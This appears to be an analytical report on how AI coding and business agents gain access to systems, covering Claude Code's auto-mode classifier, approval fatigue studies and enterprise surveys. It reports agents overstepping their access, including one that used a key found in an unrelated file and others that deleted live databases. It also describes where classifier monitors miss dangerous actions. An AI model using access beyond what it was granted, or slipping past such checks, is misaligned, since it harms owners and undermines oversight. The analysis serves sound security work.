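Suppose a Pro subscriber connected an account to a Claude app in September, expecting to approve each action. If she never chose a mode and her app was among those that switched in late October, an automated check now reviews the actions in her new sessions in her place, even though she hasn't reconnected the account or widened its permissions. She had deliberately chosen only to let the agent propose actions for her approval.

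A task can also get connectors that the user did not request. On 3 November, Anthropic added a warning to Claude Code for when a new scheduled cloud task "gets connectors you did not ask for", along with instructions for removing them. The warning is an improvement because users can now find out at the time, but the task still starts with the connectors and the user has to remove them. Under least privilege, the task would start without them and the user would add the ones it needed.

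Claude's Slack version shows that a product built for convenience can still ask for approval. Since 14 October, when an action through a connector needs someone's approval, that person gets a private card with the choices "Allow once" and "Deny". Previously, the agent refused the action. "Allow once" gives narrow permission, and the person can see what they are approving.

### Whose decision is a default?

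Anthropic made a deliberate decision about its product. It tested auto mode for months, published its reasons and gave a week's notice before changing the default in August. Anyone can look up when and why the change was made, and most companies could not offer as much for a setting on their own systems.

But Anthropic's decision fails the test for a deliberate grant of access to the shop's systems. The company has no authority over the shop's Stripe account and doesn't know that a live key is in the project folder. It made one decision for a very large number of users whose systems it had never seen. Anthropic warned in March that the classifier might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment, and it lets users describe which outside systems they trust.

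The developer has the authority and could find out what the agent can reach. Her grant passes the test if she reads the notice, checks what is in the folder and keeps auto mode, but not if she dismisses the notice because she is busy. She changes no setting in either case, so you can't tell from her settings file which happened, whereas saving a different default at least adds a line to a file.

Lee's narrower argument, that a competent designer can set safe limits on the user's behalf, still partly holds. A careful default may well be safer than what most users would choose. It works best when the designer doesn't need to know much about the user's system. OpenAI doesn't have to know about the Stripe key to stop a command from contacting Stripe, because the sandbox blocks network access whatever is in the folder. Anthropic's classifier, however, has to determine whether the developer wanted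 this particular use of the key, and it may have only a few typed sentences as evidence.

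## Do people weigh the approvals they are asked for?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and many have set up the tool to show them few. In an experiment that inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session, 86% of the testers approved it. People refuse much more often when they read a plan, or a handful of requests written in plain language. Inattention therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the prompt looks like and how many came before it.

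Most of the large-scale figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 argument for turning auto mode on by default, so the company had a reason to make human review look bad. The independent studies are smaller, and most found that people pay little attention to routine prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose the shop's developer gets 100 prompts in a day, and 97 of them are for harmless commands such as running a test. If she reads every prompt and refuses the other three, she will approve 97%. A colleague who refuses three at random will also approve 97%. You would need to know which commands each of them refused to tell who was reading.

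Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. The rise since then might mean that users had become less careful, that agents had become better at proposing sensible commands, or that a different mix of users was still answering prompts.

A more informative comparison is with plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, against 3% of individual permission requests, so they are willing to say no to the agent. But the two kinds of refusal mean different things. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, users ask for changes to a plan by pressing a button labelled "No, keep planning". A developer may therefore reject a plan because she prefers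 another design, not because she sees any danger. The figures show that people engage with plans, but not that they are thirteen times more vigilant about them.

Approving a plan, like approving a command, can also switch the session to auto mode. The first option is usually "Yes, and use auto mode", so a developer may spend ten minutes reviewing the plan without considering the change of mode.

### Approving everything in advance

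Lee gave his coding agent blanket permission for many common commands because the prompts annoyed him. Most Claude Code users have done something similar. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the shell in which the agent runs commands. About 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses the checks.

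Many of these allow-rules cover far more than the people who wrote them probably intended. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it is given, and the rule matches only the interpreter's name, so it allows any code to run.

Suppose the shop's developer gets tired of the agent asking for permission to run a Python test of the refund page, so she allows all Python commands. The agent can now write and run any other Python program without a prompt. That program could delete a folder, read the live Stripe key, issue refunds or start any other program on her computer, as far as her own account permits. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. If Anthropic's percentages refer to all active command-line users, as the wording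 suggests, almost everyone who had written a Bash rule had written one that allowed nearly anything.

She gave permission by writing the rule, but not deliberately if she thought it allowed only tests. The rule also stays in her settings. Auto mode suspends it, but Claude Code restores it when she switches to another mode, perhaps months after she has forgotten writing it.

A one-off approval can hide just as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises any code inside the script. The paper examines 290 reports of damage to files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred,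 we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage, but they show that users can't always learn from a prompt what they are approving.

Most approval prompts in commercial products are also uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most consist of a raw command on a single line. File changes and plans usually come with more detail, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit. Developers therefore get the least explanation for commands, even though commands can do the widest range of things.

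Of the 16 agent users studied for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying because "Always Allow" is usually the most consequential button on the screen, and the ordinary version gives unrestricted permission for the tool. The researchers built a version that covers only a limited set of actions or resources, so users who click it to dismiss a prompt grant less access.

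### One dangerous command among the routine ones

The strongest evidence about attention comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for what they thought was a coding study, and they worked in a test environment on projects that weren't their own. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered prompts.

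Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

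Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, which is lower than their overall rate. Six commands are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but they don't support the idea that people reliably notice what a classifier misses.

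The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Researchers call this approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop paying attention to them. General tiredness, or differences between testers with long and short sessions, could explain part of the fall. But fatigue within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the early dangerous commands. They may already have had the habit of approving requests without paying attention, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about someone else's project.

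That last possibility is the main reason for caution, because a developer who could lose her own database has more reason to read than a paid tester with nothing at risk. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated. I don't think either effect makes the result useless. Even if real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would still approve almost half of such commands.

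A test made up only of dangerous commands also can't measure how often a reviewer blocks safe ones, since software that refused everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's March results, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. But it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. That is compatible with its August claim that auto mode is safer than a typical user.

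The developer Simon Willison (2026), who writes widely read commentary on AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, and asked for more independent confirmation of claims that it resists attacks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

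The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode more than halves the risk. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. At 6.3% and 2.4%, that would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would do slightly more harm despite its lower percentage. The session and flag counts in this example are invented, and without the real ones, which could just as well favour auto mode, we can't tell which mode is safer.

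The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was risky. The manual group could then have had more harm even if manual approval helped. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands. Still, it shows that serious, unrequested harm can occur in real projects even when a person is asked for approval.

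### Do experienced users supervise in a different way?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favorable account of users' behavior. It covers Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. In its view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

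This is a reasonable way to manage a colleague and may well describe many good developers, but the figures also fit other explanations. The study plots automatic approval and interruptions separately against experience, so it doesn't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Some interruptions may come from sessions in which users still approve steps by hand.

Measuring interruptions by turn is also a problem because experienced users may set longer tasks. Suppose a beginner's turn contains 10 actions and an expert's contains 30. Interrupting 5% of the beginner's turns means one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of the expert's turns means one per 333. The expert would interrupt more turns but check the agent's actions less. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's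 defaults push beginners towards approving each step.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly to get better work out of them. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. These users do seem to have been keeping control of a consequential action, and some of the corrections may also have stopped dangerous actions.

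Independent data support the more modest claim that users stay involved. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. These developers interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. They are early adopters who were willing to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

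Most of this pushback comes after the agent has acted, which is soon enough for unreleased code but too late for a refund.

Later review can also become careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers of code changes proposed by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. The study attributes this shift to habit rather than justified trust in the agents' work, partly because the size of the proposed changes stayed flat and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. If that is right, developers who stop approving each command because they will check the result later are relying on a check that also becomes less careful over time.

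Anthropic's reading therefore seems about half right. Users still steer the work, so it would be unfair to say they have stopped supervising. But there is little evidence that they watch for dangerous actions or excessive access as closely as they watch for bad code.

### When people do weigh a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything.

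Most respondents (76.6%) claimed to check an agent's requests more carefully when they involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. Anthropic's experiment tested almost exactly this, and most testers approved the dangerous command. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough. If people do check risky requests more carefully, the 97% approval rate is not a concern, because they are skimming harmless requests and saving their attention for the rest. But I suspect that many people sincerely intend to stop at the dangerous request and fail to notice it when it arrives.

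People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

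That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, for several likely reasons. Yan's study had only 18 prompts, each described the action in everyday words, and more than a third should have been refused. A developer may approve 50 harmless commands before seeing a harmful one. The two studies also asked for different judgments. Almost everyone in Yan's study, for example, let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, which would do little harm. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68%.

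Yan also let people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about something outside its task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They blocked less than people who decided on each action individually, but felt just as much in control.

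When people have time to think, most choose the cautious-sounding option, "Ask me first." This postpones the decision until they are trying to finish a task and can approve the action by pressing a button. A company that counts the actions requiring approval could easily overestimate how much control its staff have.

These problems also occur outside AI. Salerno and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them, and that people notice security warnings less after seeing them repeatedly. Studies of browser warnings found that presentation affects how people respond, so better design can help. But Android users mostly had to judge requests for a type of access, such as location, while a developer supervising an agent has to judge a command the model has just written and whether it fits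 a task she has only loosely described.

Nearly all the data on agents come from software work, where people can test results and undo many mistakes. Yan's study is the exception, but its participants could not lose real money. A support worker who approves refunds all day might be more careful because the money is real, or less careful because every refund looks the same.

### What is left of the decision when a classifier approves?

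In auto mode, the classifier tries to work out whether the user has already authorised an action. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning through the decision. In the March tests, this second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

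Auto mode has strict rules for consent. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. Telling the agent "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of the code, doesn't lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and her approval normally covers only one action. For these blocked actions, the user has to do more than she would at a permission prompt, because she must describe what she is allowing and can't just press Enter. I think this makes approval more deliberate, though it applies to a small share of what agents do.

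For everything else, the shop's owner makes her decision when she writes the request. If she types "refund £25 to this customer for the cracked lamp", she has chosen the action, and asking her to confirm it would add little. If she types "sort out the refund queue", she has chosen a goal, and the classifier determines which refunds fall within it. No identified person has weighed each of those refunds. In most cases, a person clicking "Yes" forty times would not have weighed them either, although the clicks would have made it look that way.

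The classifier makes mistakes about consent too. In most of the March misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Outside tests have also found actions it should have stopped. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), these included commands that users had requested but that had harmful side effects.

One remedy is to let software handle routine actions and send the doubtful ones to a person. Claude Code partly does this, going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Yan tested a similar division of labour. A model passed all seven of the assistant's excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Fewer prompts may help, but people also need to know why they are being asked about a particular action.

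The agent can also stop on its own. In the February study, 12% of Claude's stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. A user who responds by pasting in a key is granting new access in the middle of a task, when she probably wants to get it finished. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent will still ask if the user's instructions call for it.

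A classifier that reviews an action also doesn't determine whether the agent should have had the access it used. It can check whether a refund fits the owner's request, but it doesn't assess why a coding agent has a live Stripe key or whether that key should allow refunds. Willison responded to the August figures by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on a human or classifier catching the bad command. Somebody has to make that choice when setting up the agent's accounts and keys, before the first prompt appears.

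## How do agents inside companies get their access?

The person who chooses an agent's accounts and keys may be an employee connecting a mailbox, a developer reusing an old login or a product manager at a software supplier. Company agents commonly get access in five ways, and security staff can miss a new agent in any of them. Most large companies have an AI policy and many review new projects, but reviews can take so long that teams bypass them.

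### An employee connects an account

Suppose the online shop's bookkeeper wants an AI assistant to collect invoices from her email. When she clicks to connect the account, her email provider shows a consent screen listing the permissions the assistant will get, such as reading and sending messages. If she agrees, the provider issues a token, and the assistant can use her mailbox until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

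The bookkeeper grants this access herself, and she sees more than people do on most other routes. But the screen shows only the types of access, not what the assistant will do with them. She only wants it to find invoices, but if the provider combines that permission with sending email, she may have to allow both.

Security staff will find out about a connection if the company requires an administrator to approve outside applications, or if somebody checks the provider's list of connected applications. They are much less likely to find out when an employee uses a personal account. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app, understands the security implications and thinks that "blocking access doesn't work". The manager gave the app data but no power to act on the company's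 systems. If the app offers connectors, giving it that power may take only a few more clicks.

The token also covers messages from colleagues and customers, who never see the consent screen. At the hospital Houston Methodist, a doctor challenged an executive because he assumed an AI project meant leadership was reading his messages. Leadership wasn't reading them, but staff needed a year's experience of the system before they trusted it to leave personal content alone, according to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026).

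### The agent works under an employee's login

A coding agent on a developer's laptop can often use whatever the developer is logged in to. She chooses to start the agent, but someone else set her account's permissions, perhaps years before the company had any agents. No screen shows her everything the agent can reach. Security staff know about her account and may know that she uses an agent, but the agent's requests can look just like hers.

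Giving an agent an employee's login is a problem because companies set people's permissions with human habits in mind. A support manager may be able to open all 80,000 customer records because she occasionally needs one of them. Nobody worries that she will read them all in one night, but an agent with her login could.

Some employees notice this and set their own limits. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't like Claude "to just act on my behalf" with other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks every tool call when a session touches live infrastructure. Both examples come from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote the feature. Both men work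 on technical systems and know where an agent could do damage with their access, which a salesperson with a login to the customer database may not know.

### A shared agent keeps its maker's access

No-code tools let employees build an agent by describing what it should do and choosing connections from a menu. When the maker shares the agent, it may run under each user's own login or keep using the maker's. Using the maker's login saves colleagues from having to set anything up, but it also lets them use the maker's access through the agent.

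Suppose the shop's operations manager builds an agent that answers questions about orders. She connects it with her own Stripe login and shares it with 12 support staff, some of whom aren't allowed to issue refunds. If the agent has a refund tool, any of the 12 can ask it for a refund, and Stripe will receive the request under the manager's name. The manager thought she was sharing a way to look up orders. Her staff see a chat window, and security staff would have to look inside the no-code platform to find out whose login the agent uses.

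In an October 2025 survey by the consultancy EY (2025), two-thirds of companies allowed employees to develop or deploy their own agents in some form. Only 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it, so about 27% of all the companies surveyed allowed it without such policies. EY also asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, 12% answered correctly, compared with 11% of chief risk officers. EY wrote the questions and sells advice on these controls, so the exact scores mean little. But if chief risk officers find the controls difficult, the shop's operations manager probably does too.

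### An agent takes over a program's account

Companies also create service accounts, which are for programs rather than people. The shop might have one for a script that copies each day's orders into the accounting system. Perhaps the account can also change orders, because a developer once needed to correct some prices. The extra permission did little harm while the script used the account, since the script did the same thing every night.

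If a developer replaces the script with an agent and keeps the account, the script's code no longer limits what happens. The agent chooses its own actions, and it can change orders. Because the existing key already works, the developer doesn't have to request a new one, so he may never fill in a form that would alert the security team to the change. The team may have reviewed the account when the company created it, but for a different program.

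Connecting an MCP server can have the same effect when the server picks up a key from its environment. Even companies that set permissions for agents may not give each agent its own credential. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) links to another VentureBeat survey, in which 22 of 37 companies that enforce agent permissions still had agents sharing credentials. The sample is very small, but these companies had at least tried to control access.

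### A supplier adds an agent

The last route needs no new connection. When a company already keeps its customer records in a supplier's software, the supplier can add an agent that has access to them. The supplier decides whether to switch the agent on by default. The company's administrator may get an email or see a line in the release notes, and can accept the change by doing nothing.

Security staff may vet a supplier carefully before the purchase and then have no reason to look again until the contract is up for renewal. A supplier can also extend an agent the customer already uses, as Anthropic did when it began copying plugins into Claude Code. A customer could ask for a contract that keeps new agents off until an administrator turns them on.

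### Why access grows

Giving an agent more access solves an immediate problem, and everyone on the team can see the benefit. When the agent can't open a folder, a colleague gives it permission and work resumes. At Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for approval to open folders, and now it runs without interruption.

Removing access has no such visible benefit and may break something. Suppose the shop's administrator notices that, in three months, the support agent hasn't used its permission to cancel subscriptions. Checking whether the agent still needs the permission would take her 15 minutes, and removing it has a 5% chance of breaking a quarterly job, which would take four hours to fix. At £40 an hour, the expected cost of removal is £18, made up of £10 for the check and £8 for repairs. If keeping the permission carries a 1 in 1,000 chance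 of a £50,000 mistake over the next year, its expected cost is £50, and the shop should remove it.

The figures are invented, but the administrator's incentives are realistic. Her colleagues will complain to her if the quarterly job breaks, but nobody will know if she prevents a £50,000 mistake. She can also easily imagine the complaints, while she has no way to work out the 1 in 1,000 figure. Leaving the permission alone is therefore sensible for her but bad for the shop.

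Periodic reviews are of limited help, because the reviewer has the same incentives and usually knows less about the agent. Expiry dates work better because access ends unless somebody acts to keep it, as with Stripe's 14-day limit on staff logins. But an agent may lose access at a busy time and stop working, and a team that has been through this once will ask for a key that doesn't expire.

Markovic describes similar advice from *Reimagine 2026*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. It recommends that companies start with human approval, give an agent more autonomy only once it has proved reliable, and be able to reduce that autonomy again. The report compares this to a new employee's probation, which has an end date when a manager has to decide whether to keep the employee. Unless a company sets such a date for an agent,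 nobody has to decide whether its access should stay, grow or shrink.

There is little direct evidence on how fast agents' permissions grow. The research firm EMA asked 202 IT and security decision-makers whether an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access", and 65% said yes, according to TechInformed. That figure combines cases where an agent got past a control with cases where it stayed within its authorised access but went beyond what the company intended. In the second kind of case, the company gave the agent more access than it meant to, which would be evidence that permissions had outgrown their purpose, but the figure doesn't show how common those cases are. EMA prepared the research for Cequence, which sells security products for agents.

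### How much power have companies given agents?

Consultancies and technology suppliers paid for many of the surveys on company agents, and they often sell remedies for the problems they report. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), for example, comes from EY, which offers risk consulting. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of respondents said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

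Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. At least 35% therefore let agents make or approve material decisions without it. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that companies gave agents access carelessly, because monitoring, detection and recovery happen after access is granted. A company could fall outside the 6% even if its directors debated every grant of access, or have excellent monitoring of agents that nobody had approved.

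Leaders with EY's full set of controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54%, against 33% of the others). The 6% with full controls amounts to only about 105 people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that companies treat monitoring as a reason to drop prior approval. That may be reasonable for actions they can reverse. Although 65% of all respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, doing so would not undo a contract the agent had already signed.

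Vanson Bourne's survey is larger but less informative about agents. The research firm asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million about five kinds of AI. More than half said that the systems their teams used could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. One of the five kinds is robotic process automation, in which software repeats fixed steps such as copying data between forms, and such software is supposed to run without review. The figure for chatbots and virtual agents (59%) was only slightly higher than for process automation (56%), so respondents may not have had anything like an unsupervised agent in mind.

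More usefully, Vanson Bourne found that 25% of companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. Of respondents, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. Pogorelec doesn't name the survey's sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on the results.

When senior leaders approve AI, they are often approving a budget. A board can consider an agent project carefully without hearing which systems the agents will log in to. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% had not set expectations for AI governance, according to a survey of 950 senior leaders by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton. Deloitte, which like EY advises companies on these matters, surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries,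 and only 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* lists clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone among the things the others lack.

### Agents that nobody approved

Some access is never submitted to a manager for approval. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use, and 32% believed people were using AI in ways their compliance team would reject. In a March survey by EY (2026), 45% of technology executives said their organisation had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees used unauthorised AI tools. At Boston University, the chief information officer estimates that 40 to 50% of people use AI at least weekly, with "some of it going rogue".

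Most of these figures concern unapproved tools, which aren't necessarily agents with access to company systems. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot leaks the contract but doesn't give the chatbot the ability to act in those systems. The surveys are better evidence that staff ignore rules about AI than that unapproved agents are common.

In another survey, EY (2026) polled 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies for a report published in September. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Those companies wouldn't know whether they had any. The other 74% could be overconfident, since an agent working under an employee's login is hard to tell apart from the employee.

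In a survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that 70% thought teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Two-thirds said their company held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM sells consulting and software for managing AI, but the executives had their own reason to complain, because they would be blamed for access that someone else had granted.

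### Slow reviews and how people avoid them

Other evidence suggests that companies do think before connecting agents to their systems. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports a later survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI, 75% of whom said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) adds that 73% had identified decisions that need human oversight and 61% said that their rules on who decides were clear and consistently applied.

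The question was about delays to "AI-driven action", though, which could mean anything from a month's legal review of a new product to a hold on a single payment, so the answers don't show how often anyone reviewed an agent's access. A request can also wait four weeks in a queue and then get five minutes of attention, so a long delay is weak evidence of careful thought.

Delays can also lead people to skip the review. Several organisations in the AWS interviews still used processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS sells tools for building agents and would benefit from quicker approvals, but EY's September survey found similar behaviour. Among companies piloting or deploying agents, 47% said that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. Of Vanson Bourne's respondents, 87% said AI projects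 needed faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

So IBM's 75% and EY's 47% can both be true, and the first may partly cause the second. Teams that submit to a review are also likely to be more careful, so a strict process may examine the safer projects and miss the riskier ones.

Reviews do seem useful when they happen. Among companies in EY's September survey that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely writes that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells assurance reviews, so it benefits from this result, but reviews that were only a formality would rarely change anything. Even a one-hour review before launch might have shown the shop that an agent meant for lookups had a live key with write access.

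### Signs that companies are pulling back

VentureBeat's surveys of its readers and panel members suggest that some companies became more cautious during 2026. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were working to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said this. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

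The two samples were separate and self-selected, and August's had only 140 people. It also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. The whole market is unlikely to have changed this much in one month, but the direction may well be right. Of the August respondents who test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed, which is a good reason to want a person involved.

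The 56% combines companies that already allow unreviewed changes (32%) with those still working towards allowing them (24%). Some of the fall could come from companies dropping a plan. Dropping a plan is easier than removing access an agent already has, so the survey is only weak evidence against the idea that access tends to grow.

Companies were similarly cautious in two other surveys. HFS Research, working with the services company Genpact, surveyed 545 senior executives, and nearly 80% still ran agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. Similarly, 59% of EY's respondents did not report letting agents make or approve material decisions. The typical large company seems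 to keep people in charge of what it considers important. It may still be careless about access it considers routine, and the executives surveyed may not know what their staff have connected.

### Companies that decide centrally

Garner Health chose to give all 550 employees Claude Code in February 2026, so they didn't have to find their own tools or hide them. The tool connects to core systems including Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which hold customer, support and company data. Magnussen says it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry, meaning data on what the agents do. Garner collects that data and has standardised much of the work.

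Garner left the autonomy level more open. Magnussen and most of his colleagues use auto mode in every session, and teams working on important intellectual property learned to adjust the classifier's strictness. Garner's rollout came before Anthropic introduced auto mode, so any connections the company approved in February might be worth reviewing now that a classifier handles most approvals.

Gusto and Nuro, a self-driving technology company, limit what their agents can do. Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that restricts which tools agents can use and inspects the traffic. The proxy can catch a badly chosen connection no matter who made it, but a command that an agent runs directly on a laptop wouldn't normally pass through it. At Nuro, letting engineers skip permission checks altogether was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer built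 a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person, then dropped it when auto mode came out. Nuro's engineers also use their settings to block the most dangerous commands.

Bradesco, one of Brazil's largest banks, classifies AI projects by risk before they start. Its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a classification tree based on whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. There are only eight combinations, so a team can get through the tree quickly and has less reason to avoid it.

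Those three questions would be useful to the shop's owner, whose support agent uses personal data, runs live and issues small refunds without a person involved. But the answers might be the same for an agent that could only look up payments. To distinguish the two, the tree would also need questions about what the agent can change and whose credential it will use. Because the assessment comes before the project starts, somebody would have to repeat it when an administrator raises the refund limit or a supplier adds a tool.

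## What do incidents show about how the access came about?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents destroyed four live databases and took an Amazon service offline, with no attacker involved. In two of these five accidents, the owner had knowingly let the agent work on live systems. In another two, people hadn't noticed how much the agent could reach. In the fifth, at a company called PocketOS, the agent used a key it had found in an unrelated file.

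How the agents got their access matters for the claim that people decide what AI controls. But sorting accidents by how access arose depends heavily on what the owners say they knew. Owners who say they didn't know about the access can blame a supplier, so their accounts are most convincing when the supplier confirms the details.

### Two reports that don't qualify

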